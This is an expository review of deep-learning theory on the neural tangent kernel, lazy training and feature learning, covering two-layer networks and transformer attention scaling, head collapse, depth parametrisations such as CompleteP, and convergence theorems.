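# Feature learning and the neural tangent kernel in transformers: what has been proved about when training goes beyond a fixed kernel

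## Kernel training and feature learning: the definitions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate quantities, called its features or its representation. The usual explanation for why deep learning works is that training finds features suited to the task. Very wide networks can also be trained to fit their data while their features hardly change. Such a network behaves like a linear predictor over features set by its random starting weights, independently of the labels. Theorists call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. They call it feature learning, or the rich regime, when the representation changes substantially in response to the data. Theorists first drew this distinction for simple layered networks, but it applies equally to transformers,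 the attention-based architecture of today's language models.

Theorists care about the difference because the kernel regime is the part of deep learning they can solve. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that kernel theory can accurately predict a linearised network's test error on arbitrary target functions. They add that the theory leaves out representation learning, and so often overestimates how many samples a real network needs. For some targets, kernel methods need exponentially many samples where a trained network needs a modest polynomial number. The regime also matters for interpretability, which looks for human-readable features and circuits inside trained networks, because hidden layers that are still essentially random after training contain no learned features.

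### Gradient descent, a two-layer network, an attention head

θ stands for all the network's weights, and f(x; θ) for its output on input x. A common measure of error on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the squared loss, ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent repeatedly moves θ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the step size (or learning rate) η scales that distance. Proofs often use gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as η shrinks to zero.

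The standard object of study is the two-layer network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x),

with m hidden neurons. Neuron j takes the inner product of the input with its weight vector wⱼ and applies a nonlinear function σ, for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The values σ(wⱼ·x) are the features, and the output weights aⱼ combine them. If training changes only the aⱼ, the network is a linear predictor over random features.

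A softmax attention head works on a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_T, one per input token. Three weight matrices turn each vector into a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The head scores every pair of positions by the inner product qᵢ·kⱼ, usually divided by the square root of the key dimension. For each position i, the softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. The head then outputs the average of the values vⱼ under these weights. With W_Q and W_K frozen, the output is linear in W_V. Training W_Q and W_K changes how much weight each token gets, and the two matrices enter the score as a product.

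### The neural tangent kernel

Let θ₀ be the random starting weights. Close to θ₀, a first-order expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is still a nonlinear function of x, but it is linear in θ. It is a linear predictor with one feature per weight, namely that weight's entry in ∇f(x; θ₀).

A gradient step on the squared loss moves the weights by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ). Taking the inner product with ∇f(x) gives the resulting change in the output at any input x, to first order:

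change in f(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It determines how far an error on training example xᵢ shifts the prediction at x. For the two-layer network it is a sum of two parts:

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x′) + (x·x′)(1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′).

The part without derivatives comes from training the output weights, and the part with σ′ comes from training the hidden ones.

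K generally changes as θ does, so the formula describes only one step. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it describes the whole of training in the limit of infinite width. Their result covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth, with Gaussian initial weights, a factor of 1/√width in each layer and a smooth enough nonlinearity. As the hidden widths go to infinity (one after another, in the proof), the NTK at initialisation converges to a fixed, non-random kernel and remains equal to it under gradient flow for any fixed training time. In their experiments with four-layer networks, 200 steps of training visibly inflated the kernel at width 500 and left it almost unchanged at width 10,000.

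Once K is constant, the training errors obey a linear differential equation. The component of the error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue, so the network fits the kernel's dominant directions first. If the matrix is invertible, training ends at

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Here f₀ is the network at initialisation, X is the list of training inputs, y is the list of labels, K(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each training input. The formula is kernel regression on the initial network's errors. The labels do not affect K.

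### Large outputs make any network lazy

Infinite width is only one way to reach this regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, attribute lazy training to the scale of the model's output. Suppose the output is αh(w), where w is the weights and α is a large constant. To change the output by a given amount, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far as they would without the factor α, and the gradient of h barely changes over that distance. The linear approximation therefore stays accurate until the model has fit the data.

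Their criterion compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the gradient changes. For squared loss and a target y*, training is lazy when

κ = ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / (α ‖Dh(w₀)‖²)

is much smaller than 1, where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives of h in the weights. The 1/α helps only if the starting output αh(w₀) does not itself grow with α. The easy remedy is to make it zero, for instance by subtracting the initial function, or by pairing each neuron with a copy of opposite sign. Under that condition, over a fixed training time on the loss divided by α², Chizat and colleagues proved that the weights move by order 1/α and stay within order 1/α² of the linearised model's weights, and that the two outputs differ by order 1/α.

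Width also affects training through κ. For a two-layer network that sums m neurons with a prefactor s(m) and random mean-zero terms, κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·s(m)). This bound vanishes as the network widens if s(m) = 1/√m, but not if s(m) = 1/m. In the second case, the network has a different infinite-width limit, the mean-field limit, in which the neurons move.

The smallest example needs two weights. Let f = αuv, with target 1 and a start at u = 1, v = 0, so that the initial output is zero. The gradient of f is (αv, αu), and the NTK is the number

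K = α²(u² + v²),

which starts at α². Gradient flow on the squared loss gives u′ = α(1 − f)v and v′ = α(1 − f)u. Multiplying the u equation by u and the v equation by v gives the same right-hand side, so u² − v² never changes, and it began at 1. Training stops when f = 1, that is, when uv = 1/α. From the identity (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², the final value of u² + v² is √(1 + 4/α²). Since u² + v² began at 1, this is also the factor by which the kernel has grown. In this example κ is exactly 1/α. The linearised model is f = αv, with u playing no part, and it would finish at v = 1/α.

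| α | κ | final u | final v | final v if linearised | growth of kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00005 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.0002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.24 | 3.08 | 10 | 20 |

The architecture is the same in every row. At α = 100, the true and linearised models agree to several digits. At α = 0.1, the weights have to grow before the output can reach 1, and each weight's growth speeds up the other's.

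Chizat and colleagues also varied α in the image classifier VGG-11, trained on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell as α grew and then levelled off, as expected if the network was approaching its linearisation. Widened versions of VGG-11 reached 61.7% when linearised and 89.7% when trained normally; for ResNet, the figures were 56.7% and 91.0%. Part of that gap is an optimisation failure, since the linearised VGG-11 classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning of the linear problem, and they cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%.

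### Three meanings of "beyond the kernel"

Papers that report a network going beyond the kernel regime may mean any of these:

- **Movement.** The hidden features, or the NTK, change substantially during training.
- **Non-kernel dynamics.** In the limit of infinite width, no single fixed kernel describes how the network's function evolves.
- **Separation.** The trained network succeeds within some budget of samples, width or time, and no fixed-feature predictor of a stated class can succeed within it.

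Movement can be measured, but showing separation requires a proof that a whole class of methods fails. Theorists have given such proofs for parity functions.

The standard formal treatment of the first two is by Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They study parametrisations, the rules by which initial weights, multipliers and learning rates scale with the width n. A parametrisation *admits feature learning* if, for some training procedure, some input and some fixed number of steps, the typical coordinate of the last hidden layer changes by an amount that does not shrink to zero as n grows. It is *in the kernel regime* if there is one kernel K such that, for every training procedure, every input and every step, the limiting function obeys

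fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) − η K(x, xₜ) ℓ′(fₜ(xₜ), yₜ),

where (xₜ, yₜ) is the example used at step t and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss in the prediction. Both are properties of a scaling rule, and neither says what one particular finite network did.

The difference can be seen in a two-layer network, where one gradient step changes each hidden neuron in proportion to its output weight. In the NTK parametrisation that weight has size 1/√n, so each neuron's change is of order 1/√n and vanishes as the width n goes to infinity. The mean-field parametrisation shrinks the output weight to 1/n but multiplies the hidden layer's effective learning rate by n, so the change is of order one. Yang and Hu proved that for multilayer networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, every parametrisation in which training neither diverges nor stalls at infinite width gives either kernel training or feature learning, never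 both. The default scaling in common software is stable only with a learning rate of order 1/n, which puts it in the kernel class at infinite width. Their alternative, the maximal update parametrisation (μP), changes every layer's features as much as stability allows, and later work extended the idea to attention.

In the kernel regime, the inner products between last-layer features, divided by n, are the same after training as before. Pretraining the network on one task therefore does not help a new linear layer fitted on those features for another task.

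Features can move even when training follows a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu give as an exception a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, in which only the hidden weights are trained. Its output is linear in those weights, so the NTK is exactly constant, yet the hidden features can move by an order-one amount. Their theorem excludes this case by its assumption on the nonlinearity.

Nor does movement imply separation, and the two-weight example is enough to show it. Give it an input, f(x) = αuvx, and train it on the single example x = 1, y = 1. The NTK is now α²(u² + v²)xx′. At α = 0.1 it grows twentyfold, and the training path is nothing like the linearised one. The learned function is f(x) = x for every α, and a linear fit on the fixed feature x finds the same function from the same example. All the kernel's movement was in its size, with none in its shape. (A measure of kernel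 change that ignores overall scale, as many do, would register no movement here at all.)

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found the same gap in experiments between how much the kernel or features change and how much the network gains from the change. They call the size of the change the strength of feature learning. They define its quality as the test error of the network's NTK predictor minus that of the network itself. They trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain nothing that generalises, so a measure of useful features should distinguish the two cases, but the change in the NTK did not do so for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

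For a fully connected network on staircase functions (sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term builds on the last), the measure separated true from shuffled labels from about 3,000 examples on, before the network's output was rescaled. Multiplying the output by 100 erased the difference but changed test error little. The network was finite, so this factor may not have taken it all the way to the lazy limit, but the result shows that the measure responds to a scale factor that matters little for generalisation. Counting how many last-layer features the trained function uses also failed to separate true from shuffled labels.

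The quality measure also has limits, because its result depends on the sample size. On staircase functions, Göring and colleagues saw the network overtake its NTK by orders of magnitude beyond roughly 1,000 training examples, whereas on CIFAR-10 a wide ResNet and its NTK learned at a similar rate up to about 10,000. The result also depends on the baseline, because beating a network's own NTK is much easier than beating every fixed-feature method. In the CIFAR-10 results of Chizat and colleagues, the linearised ResNet scored 34 points below the trained one, but a random-feature method from earlier work reached 84.2%, less than seven points below the trained ResNet.

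### Disagreements over the definition

Simon and colleagues call the definition of feature learning "much debated" and say everyone agrees on only one requirement, that the hidden activations on a given input must change from their initial values. Even this requirement is awkward to apply. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that any finite network trivially passes the infinite-width test, since its features always change a little. To address this, the paper tracks finite quantities, including which ReLU neurons are active.

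St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, arguing that features can be defined, and do evolve, inside the lazy regime. They start from a remark by Jacot and colleagues that each hidden neuron changes less as the width grows, but that together the changes are significant and allow the lower layers to learn. St-Arnaud and colleagues therefore consider the whole layer, and argue that the inner product between two inputs' hidden vectors varies during training, with probability one, even as the width grows.

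This is compatible with Yang and Hu's theorem because they divide the inner product by n. The undivided inner product is of order n, and by their estimates, training in the kernel regime changes it by at most order √n. Whether that change counts as feature learning depends on what the features are used for. A linear layer retrained on the features cannot benefit from such a small relative change, which is a good reason to divide by n.

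The supporting experiment is less clear. St-Arnaud and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a text corpus and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. The distance averaged 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while the largest change in any single neuron rose from 0.096 to 0.138. In the kernel limit, the single-neuron change should shrink with width and the layer's total should level off. Both rose, so these networks may not have been following the limit. St-Arnaud and colleagues also object that Yang and Hu's case rests on networks without nonlinearities. This objection applies to the word-embedding experiment, in which embeddings from the kernel limit came out essentially random, but the theorem itself covers deep nonlinear networks.

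Feature learning can also be defined by what it achieves. According to *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026), most existing work examines only whether parameters, representations or kernels change. For regression problems, the paper proposes a definition based on whether the learned features reduce estimation error by a quantifiable amount, and it presents this definition as a first attempt.

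Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, use the geometry of the representation to measure how much feature learning occurs, rather than whether it occurs. For each class of inputs, they take the cloud of hidden activations that the class produces. They then find the smallest number of dimensions into which the clouds can be randomly projected while a flat boundary can still separate them under random two-way groupings of the classes. The smaller this number, the higher the *manifold capacity*. For a two-layer network after a single gradient step, they proved that capacity rises with the learning rate, which in that setting controls how much label information enters the hidden weights, and that test accuracy increases with capacity. In experiments with two-layer networks on synthetic data, they varied an output scale to move training from lazy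 to rich. Capacity tracked this scale better than weight change or the alignment of the NTK with the labels did.

Because capacity describes a representation at one moment, it can also reflect useful features that existed before training. Chou and colleagues found recurrent networks that started with different capacities but ended with about the same capacity, so the networks that started lower had learned more. They also found that more movement can do harm. When they pushed VGG-11 far into the rich regime on CIFAR-10, it remained accurate on that dataset. But a linear classifier trained on its features to recognise new classes from CIFAR-100 did drastically worse than one trained on the features of a moderately rich network.

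## Transformers of infinite width: which scalings let attention learn

A two-layer network can grow only by adding neurons, but a transformer can grow in several ways. It has L layers, each with H attention heads, and each head compares tokens using queries and keys with N entries. Between layers, every token has a vector of NH entries, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Sending N, H or L to infinity gives different limits. In some of them the residual stream learns features while the attention pattern never changes, so showing that the network learns features does not show that its attention learns.

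Whether attention learns at infinite width depends largely on how the model scales the inner product q·k of a query and a key. Standard transformers divide it by √N, whereas μP divides it by N.

### Many random heads

A wide random network usually behaves like a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The standard proofs need the output coordinates to become independent as the network's width N grows. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) showed why they don't in a single attention head whose scores are scaled by 1/√N. A sequence of T tokens has a T × T table of scores, whose size doesn't depend on N. The scores remain random in the limit, and every output coordinate averages the head's values with the same random weights, so the coordinates stay dependent. In a simulation with N = 1,000, the output of one head was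 visibly non-Gaussian, while the output of 100 heads was close to Gaussian.

Letting the number of heads grow along with N solves the problem. Hron and colleagues proved that the scores then become independent across heads and that the layer's output converges to a Gaussian process with kernel

κ_ab(x, x′) = Σᵢⱼ κ̃ᵢⱼ(x, x′) E[p_ai(x) p_bj(x′)].

Here a, b, i and j are token positions, κ̃ is the kernel of the layer's inputs, p_ai is the weight that position a gives to position i, and E averages over random heads. They also derived the matching NTK, which is deterministic. In the NTK parametrisation, training this infinite network is kernel regression with a kernel averaged over random attention patterns.

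Greg Yang had earlier proposed dividing the attention scores by N, which gives a Gaussian limit even for one head. But if W_Q and W_K are initialized independently, the scores then converge to zero, so the softmax gives each of the T tokens a weight of 1/T and the layer only averages the sequence. Starting with W_Q = W_K avoids this, because each token's weight on itself is then large. However, Hron and colleagues proved that no single fixed pattern of weights can reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer for all input kernels. A suitable distribution over patterns can, so variety among the heads matters even before training.

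The two factors also lead to different NTKs. Under 1/√N the formula contains the term 4κ, and under 1/N it contains only 2κ. The missing part can be traced to the queries and keys. The gradient of a score with respect to W_Q has a squared size proportional to |k|² divided by the square of the scaling factor, and |k|² is about N. That gives a number of order one under 1/√N, but only 1/N under 1/N. So if a transformer trains as a kernel method with 1/N scores, W_Q and W_K contribute nothing. With 1/√N they do contribute: each head's attention moves by a vanishing amount, but there are infinitely many heads, and their small changes add up in the output. (The 1/√N formula replaces the softmax by the identity function, because the average over heads has no closed form otherwise.)

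Attention improved these kernels' predictions only a little. On CIFAR-10, the best attention NTK reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for an NTK that averages over all image positions. That attention NTK weighted positions by distance, not content. On IMDb film reviews, an attention NTK reached 86.1%, compared with 85.0% for linear regression on averaged word vectors. The best trained systems of the time reached 97.4%, but they differed from the kernels in much more than whether they learned features.

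### What alignment does to a score

The argument for 1/N comes from what happens during training. If N = 64 and the entries of q and k are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, their inner product is a sum of 64 terms of random sign, so its typical size is √64 = 8. Dividing by √N gives a typical score size of 1, and dividing by N gives 0.125.

Training makes the two vectors dependent. The gradient of q·k with respect to k is q, so a gradient step moves the key along the query, and likewise the query along the key. If the two become fully aligned, all 64 terms are positive and the inner product is about 64.

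| | 1/√N, N = 64 | 1/N, N = 64 | 1/√N, N = 1,024 | 1/N, N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaligned | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.03 |
| aligned | 8 | 1 | 32 | 1 |

Suppose one of 100 tokens has the aligned score and the others have a score of zero. Under 1/√N, that token gets 97% of the attention at N = 64 and practically all of it at N = 1,024. Under 1/N, it gets 2.7% at either size. A constant multiplier can strengthen this weak preference, and a multiplier tuned on a small model will still suit a large one. The same argument applies to partial alignment, where a correlation of ρ between query and key gives a score of ρ√N under 1/√N and ρ under 1/N.

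This reasoning assumes that training moves each entry of the keys and queries by an amount of order one. Smaller movements would allow other powers of N.

### Training in the limit

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, worked out which powers are possible using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces a large interacting system with a typical component and a set of averages. They state their results informally and hold the number of training steps, batch size and sequence length fixed as the network grows.

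Their transformer has the output

f = w·h / (γ₀NH),

where h is the final residual stream averaged over tokens, w is the readout vector and γ₀ is a constant that controls how strongly the features move. The NTK parametrisation would have 1/√(NH) in place of 1/(NH). As in the mean-field two-layer network, the learning rate has to compensate for the smaller output, and the right correction depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient of a small batch as it is, while Adam rescales each entry of the gradient by its typical size.

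| Optimiser | Learning rate inside the network | Rescaling of first and last layers |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | η₀ · N · H · L^(2α_L − 1) | L^(1/2 − α_L) |
| Adam | η₀ · N^(−1/2) · H^(−1/2) · L^(α_L − 1) | L^(1 − α_L) |

The power α_L concerns depth and can be ignored while L is fixed. For SGD, the factor NH compensates for the small output. With Adam, the learning rate alone determines how far an entry moves, which here is about 1/√(NH). Each layer also has a multiplier of 1/√(NH), so the changes to NH aligned entries add up to order one.

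The score is k·q/N^α, with α between 1/2 and 1. Bordelon and colleagues chose multipliers and initial weights so that the entries of k and q start at order one but move only by order N^(α−1). At α = 1/2 and N = 64, each entry of the key moves by about 1/8. If all 64 movements line up with the query, q·k changes by about 8 and the score by about 1. The same calculation gives a change of order one for every α in the range, so the smaller key movements would appear to make 1/√N as good as 1/N.

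This count covers only the forward pass. For the keys to start at order one but move slowly, the construction needs a small multiplier and large initial weights, with entries of order N^(1−α), which is √N at α = 1/2. Error signals pass backward through the same weights, and after two or more steps of SGD they diverge as N grows unless the entries of the initial W_Q and W_K are of order one. But with weights that small, the initial scores vanish in the limit, as they do at α = 1. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that any stable limit in N under SGD needs α = 1.

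At finite N, 1/√N with slow keys is still usable. In vision transformers with 16 heads, the best learning rate stayed about the same under both powers as N increased.

Whether the case α = 1/2 counts as feature learning depends on the definition. The individual entries of k and q change by a vanishing amount, so they fail the coordinate test that Yang and Hu apply to the last hidden layer, but the attention weights change by an amount of order one. Bordelon and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to look for feature learning in quantities such as the attention matrix, and that seems right for deciding whether a head has learned which tokens to attend to.

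### Why uniform attention stays put in one parametrisation and moves in the other

With 1/N scores, attention starts out uniform in the limit whatever the parametrisation. Whether it stays uniform depends on γ₀. To leading order, Bordelon and colleagues' equations make one training step change a head's score by

γ₀ · c · (|q|² + |k|²)/N,

where c collects the error, the step size and the similarity of the tokens involved. The ratio |q|²/N is of order one. In μP, γ₀ is a constant, so the score moves by an amount that does not vanish. Setting γ₀ = 1/√(NH) turns the output factor into 1/√(NH), which is the NTK parametrisation, and the same formula then gives a change of order 1/√(NH). The scores start at zero in the limit and also move by zero, so the head averages the sequence forever. This is the same fact as the missing query and key terms in the NTK of Hron and colleagues.

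In μP, attention starts learning slightly late. At the first step, a head's output matrix is random and unrelated to the error, so almost no signal reaches the queries and keys. That step trains the output matrix, and over the following steps the error begins to depend on which tokens the head attends to.

### Head collapse

The formula for the score also makes all heads behave identically as N grows, so a layer with sixteen heads computes what one head would. The quantity |q|²/N is the average of the squares of q's N entries, and it converges to the same number in every head. All heads start with zero scores and receive the same change at each step. Bordelon and colleagues make this precise by induction over training steps. If the inner products of queries, keys and values agree across heads up to some time, then the heads' effects on the residual stream also agree, as do the inner products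 at the next step. The key vectors themselves still differ from head to head, but attention depends only on their inner products with queries.

The collapse can be measured in models of ordinary size. Bordelon and colleagues trained vision transformers for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, a large dataset of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and compared the attention variables of different heads. When scores were scaled by 1/N, the variance of these variables across heads fell as N⁻², whereas the variance of the scores at initialisation falls only as 1/N. With 1/√N scaling and slow keys, the variance across heads did not fall with N.

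Heads remain different if N stays fixed and H goes to infinity instead. Each head then follows its own random path, independent of the others, and the residual stream receives an average over all heads, which becomes deterministic. This limit exists for every α between 1/2 and 1. It extends the description that Hron and colleagues proved at initialisation to all of training, except that the residual stream generally stops being Gaussian once it learns. In small vision transformers with N = 4 and two layers, the squared distance between the outputs and those of a stand-in for the infinite model shrank as 1/H early in training and more slowly later.

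Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models with Adam for 10,000 steps on the C4 web-text dataset. They started from N = 8, H = 8 and four layers and enlarged one dimension at a time. Adding heads helped about equally under both scalings. Enlarging N helped substantially more under 1/√N than under 1/N, as one would expect if different heads are useful and 1/N makes them alike. The models were very small, with a loss around 5, and the limit theory describes SGD rather than Adam, so the result is more a reason for caution about large N than a recommendation for large models. In practice, designers often hold N fixed and add heads, which avoids the large-N limit where 1/N scaling makes heads alike.

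### Depth

Each layer contains an attention block and a small two-layer network, and both add their outputs to the residual stream. For a deep model, the additions need a factor that depends on L:

new stream = old stream + L^(−α_L) · block(old stream), with α_L between 1/2 and 1.

If α_L is below 1/2, the residual stream blows up at initialisation, because the sum of L random additions is about √L times the size of one. If α_L is above 1, the updates inside the blocks diverge. For α_L from 1/2 to 1, with the learning rates in the table, training each layer changes the stream by order 1/L. These L changes add up to order one, so the residual stream learns throughout this range.

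At α_L = 1/2, the attention inside the blocks learns less as depth L grows. Bordelon and colleagues found that a training step changes the attention scores, through W_Q and W_K, by order L^(α_L − 1). With 64 layers, the change at α_L = 1/2 is an eighth of the change at α_L = 1, and it goes to zero as L grows. The weights inside the blocks keep moving only at α_L = 1. With α_L = 1/2 and both N and L infinite, all scores are zero at all times, so every attention layer averages the sequence throughout training, even though the network learns features by the usual test.

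A drawback of α_L = 1 is that a very deep network barely changes its input at initialisation, because the random contributions of its blocks add up to only about 1/√L. On CIFAR-5M, models with 64 layers trained more slowly at first than models with four, although the kernels of their final features were similar after enough training.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, describe the same difference as laziness of individual layers. They compare the change Δh in a layer's output, when only some set θ of earlier weights takes a step, with the change Δh_lin in its linear approximation in θ. The layer is lazy with respect to θ if it is not exactly linear in θ at finite size and yet

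|Δh − Δh_lin| / |Δh_lin| → 0 as width and depth go to infinity.

The first condition excludes cases like Yang and Hu's linear network, where the architecture makes the kernel constant. Laziness in this sense is defined for one layer with respect to one set of weights, so a network in the rich regime can contain lazy layers. *Complete feature learning* means that neither the output nor any hidden layer is lazy with respect to any subset of the weights.

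A block with two scalar weights is enough to show why the power of L matters:

h_new = h + L^(−α_L) · w₂w₁h.

A stable update moves each weight by order L^(α_L − 1). The part of the change that is linear in these movements has size L^(−α_L) · L^(α_L − 1) = 1/L, whatever α_L is. The remaining part contains the product of both movements and has size L^(α_L − 2). The ratio of the remaining part to the linear part is therefore L^(α_L − 1), which does not shrink with depth at α_L = 1 but falls as 1/√L at α_L = 1/2. Dey and colleagues measured the 1/√L rate in simulations of the toy model. They extend the calculation to any block of bounded depth, including attention, by counting the powers of L in each higher-order term. They present the calculation as a heuristic for why α_L = 1 works well, and call the parametrisation with this exponent CompleteP.

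The CompleteP experiments used language models with up to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The baseline was μP with no correction for depth. In the table, width is the number of entries in the residual stream, and the last column gives the training computation CompleteP saved relative to μP.

| Shape | Loss, μP | Loss, α_L = 1/2 | Loss, CompleteP | Computation saved |
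|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The 32-layer shape was the best of those Dey and colleagues tried at this size. Across depths from 2 to 128 layers, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate and initial weight scale stable. An earlier paper by Greg Yang and colleagues had argued that no value of α_L keeps the best settings stable across depth, and that α_L = 1/2 works best in practice because it keeps the features of different layers more diverse. Dey and colleagues' results count against both claims for these models.

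The experiments are weaker evidence that laziness itself increases the compute needed for training. Dey and colleagues attribute the growing gap at large depth to μP's settings being out of tune there, and a badly tuned learning rate would hurt a network whether or not its layers were lazy. In the table, α_L = 1/2 did worse than μP with no depth correction, which the theory of lazy layers does not by itself predict. The compute savings were also estimated from a scaling curve fitted to three model sizes. The experiments kept N at 64 and increased width by adding heads, so they do not test whether scaling attention scores by 1/N makes heads collapse.

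### A convergence theorem for the joint limit

None of these limits guarantees that training reaches a good solution. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a simplified model with only attention layers, where the key matrix is fixed to the identity and the query has an extra bias vector. Width is the number of heads, each of finite dimension, so a layer is a probability distribution over heads, and the heads can remain different. Depth is continuous, which corresponds to α_L = 1, and the number of tokens can also be infinite.

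They first show that gradient flow in this limit exists and is unique if the initial value matrices are bounded. Their convergence theorem does require a small initial loss. With n training examples, the condition is

initial loss < C λ₀³ / n³,

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the part of the NTK that comes from the value matrices, integrated over depth, and C depends on the size of the initial weights. If λ₀ is positive and the condition holds, the loss falls to zero at least as fast as exp(−Cλ₀t/n). The positivity is a mild demand: for finite sequences whose tokens are independent draws from a distribution with a density, it holds almost surely under suitable initialisations. The bound on the loss is severe. Doubling the number of examples divides the permitted loss by eight, even if λ₀ stays the same.

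One natural initialisation sets all value matrices to zero. The transformer then initially returns each input token unchanged, so with squared loss the initial loss is half the average squared distance between input tokens and their targets. In this case, the condition requires the targets to lie close to the inputs.

The proof also requires the weights to stay close enough to their initial values that λ₀ falls by at most half. The small initial loss ensures that training ends before the weights leave this region. So although the scaling permits attention to learn, convergence follows from the kernel staying well-conditioned, and the theorem does not show an advantage over a fixed-feature predictor. Barboni and colleagues also prove a result without the small initial loss, but it assumes that the weights stay bounded and the NTK stays well-conditioned throughout training. One can check these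 conditions numerically during a run, but they are hard to guarantee beforehand.

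## A shallow transformer that provably trains as a kernel method

Training follows a nearly fixed kernel as long as the weights stay close to their starting values. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) enforce this by projection in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*. After each gradient step, they return any weights outside a small region around the starting values to the edge of that region. This lets them bound the training error of a transformer with finitely many heads and ordinary softmax attention. The theorem guarantees that kernel training succeeds on certain targets, but does not compare it with anything else.

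### The model

An input is a sequence of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, each a vector of d numbers with length at most 1. The query q is not trained; it can be a constant vector or, for example, the last token. Head i gives token t the score xₜ·Wᵢq, where one trained d × d matrix Wᵢ stands in for the product of the query and key matrices. If pₜ are the resulting softmax weights, the head computes the average

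aᵢ = Σₜ pₜ xₜ,

and the network's output is

f(X) = (1/√m) Σᵢ cᵢ σ(uᵢ·aᵢ).

The width m is the number of heads. Each head feeds a single neuron, with input weights uᵢ and output weight cᵢ. The activation function σ and its first two derivatives must be bounded, which allows tanh but not ReLU.

The entries of Wᵢ and uᵢ start as standard Gaussians, and cᵢ starts at +1 or −1. As in the first section, heads come in pairs with the same Wᵢ and uᵢ but opposite cᵢ, so the initial output is zero.

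The projection keeps cᵢ, uᵢ and Wᵢ within ρ_c/√m, ρ_u/√m and ρ_w/√m of their starting values, where the three ρ's are constants. Each head can therefore move less as the number of heads m increases.

Attention can therefore change very little during training. Since token and query vectors have norm at most 1, no attention score can change by more than ρ_w/√m. With ρ_w = 3 and 256 heads, that limit is 0.19, so a token's softmax weight can change by at most a factor of 1.45. With 10,000 heads, the factor is at most 1.06.

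### The three parts of the kernel

As m grows, the NTK at initialisation converges to a non-random kernel, as in the many-heads limit of Hron and colleagues. It has one part for each kind of weight:

K_c = E[σ(u·a) σ(u·a′)]

K_u = E[σ′(u·a) σ′(u·a′) (a·a′)]

K_w = (q·q′) E[σ′(u·a) σ′(u·a′) uᵀMM′u]

E is the average over the random starting weights of one head, and the primes on a, q and M mark the second input. K_c comes from training the output weights, K_u from training the feed-forward weights, and K_w from training the attention. Together, K_c and K_u are the two-layer kernel from the first section, with a randomly weighted average of tokens in place of the input.

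The matrix M describes how a head's output responds to a change in its attention. Suppose the score of each token t rises by a small amount sₜ. The softmax weights still have to sum to one, so the head's output changes by Σₜ pₜ sₜ (xₜ − a). If the rise comes from a change ΔW in the attention matrix, then sₜ = xₜ·ΔWq, and the output changes by MΔWq, with

M = Σₜ pₜ (xₜ − a)(xₜ − a)ᵀ.

M is the covariance of the tokens, weighted by the attention they receive. If a head's tokens are all identical, M = 0 and its attention gets no gradient, because reweighting identical tokens doesn't change the head's output. M is also 0, and the attention again gets no gradient, if the head puts all its weight on one token.

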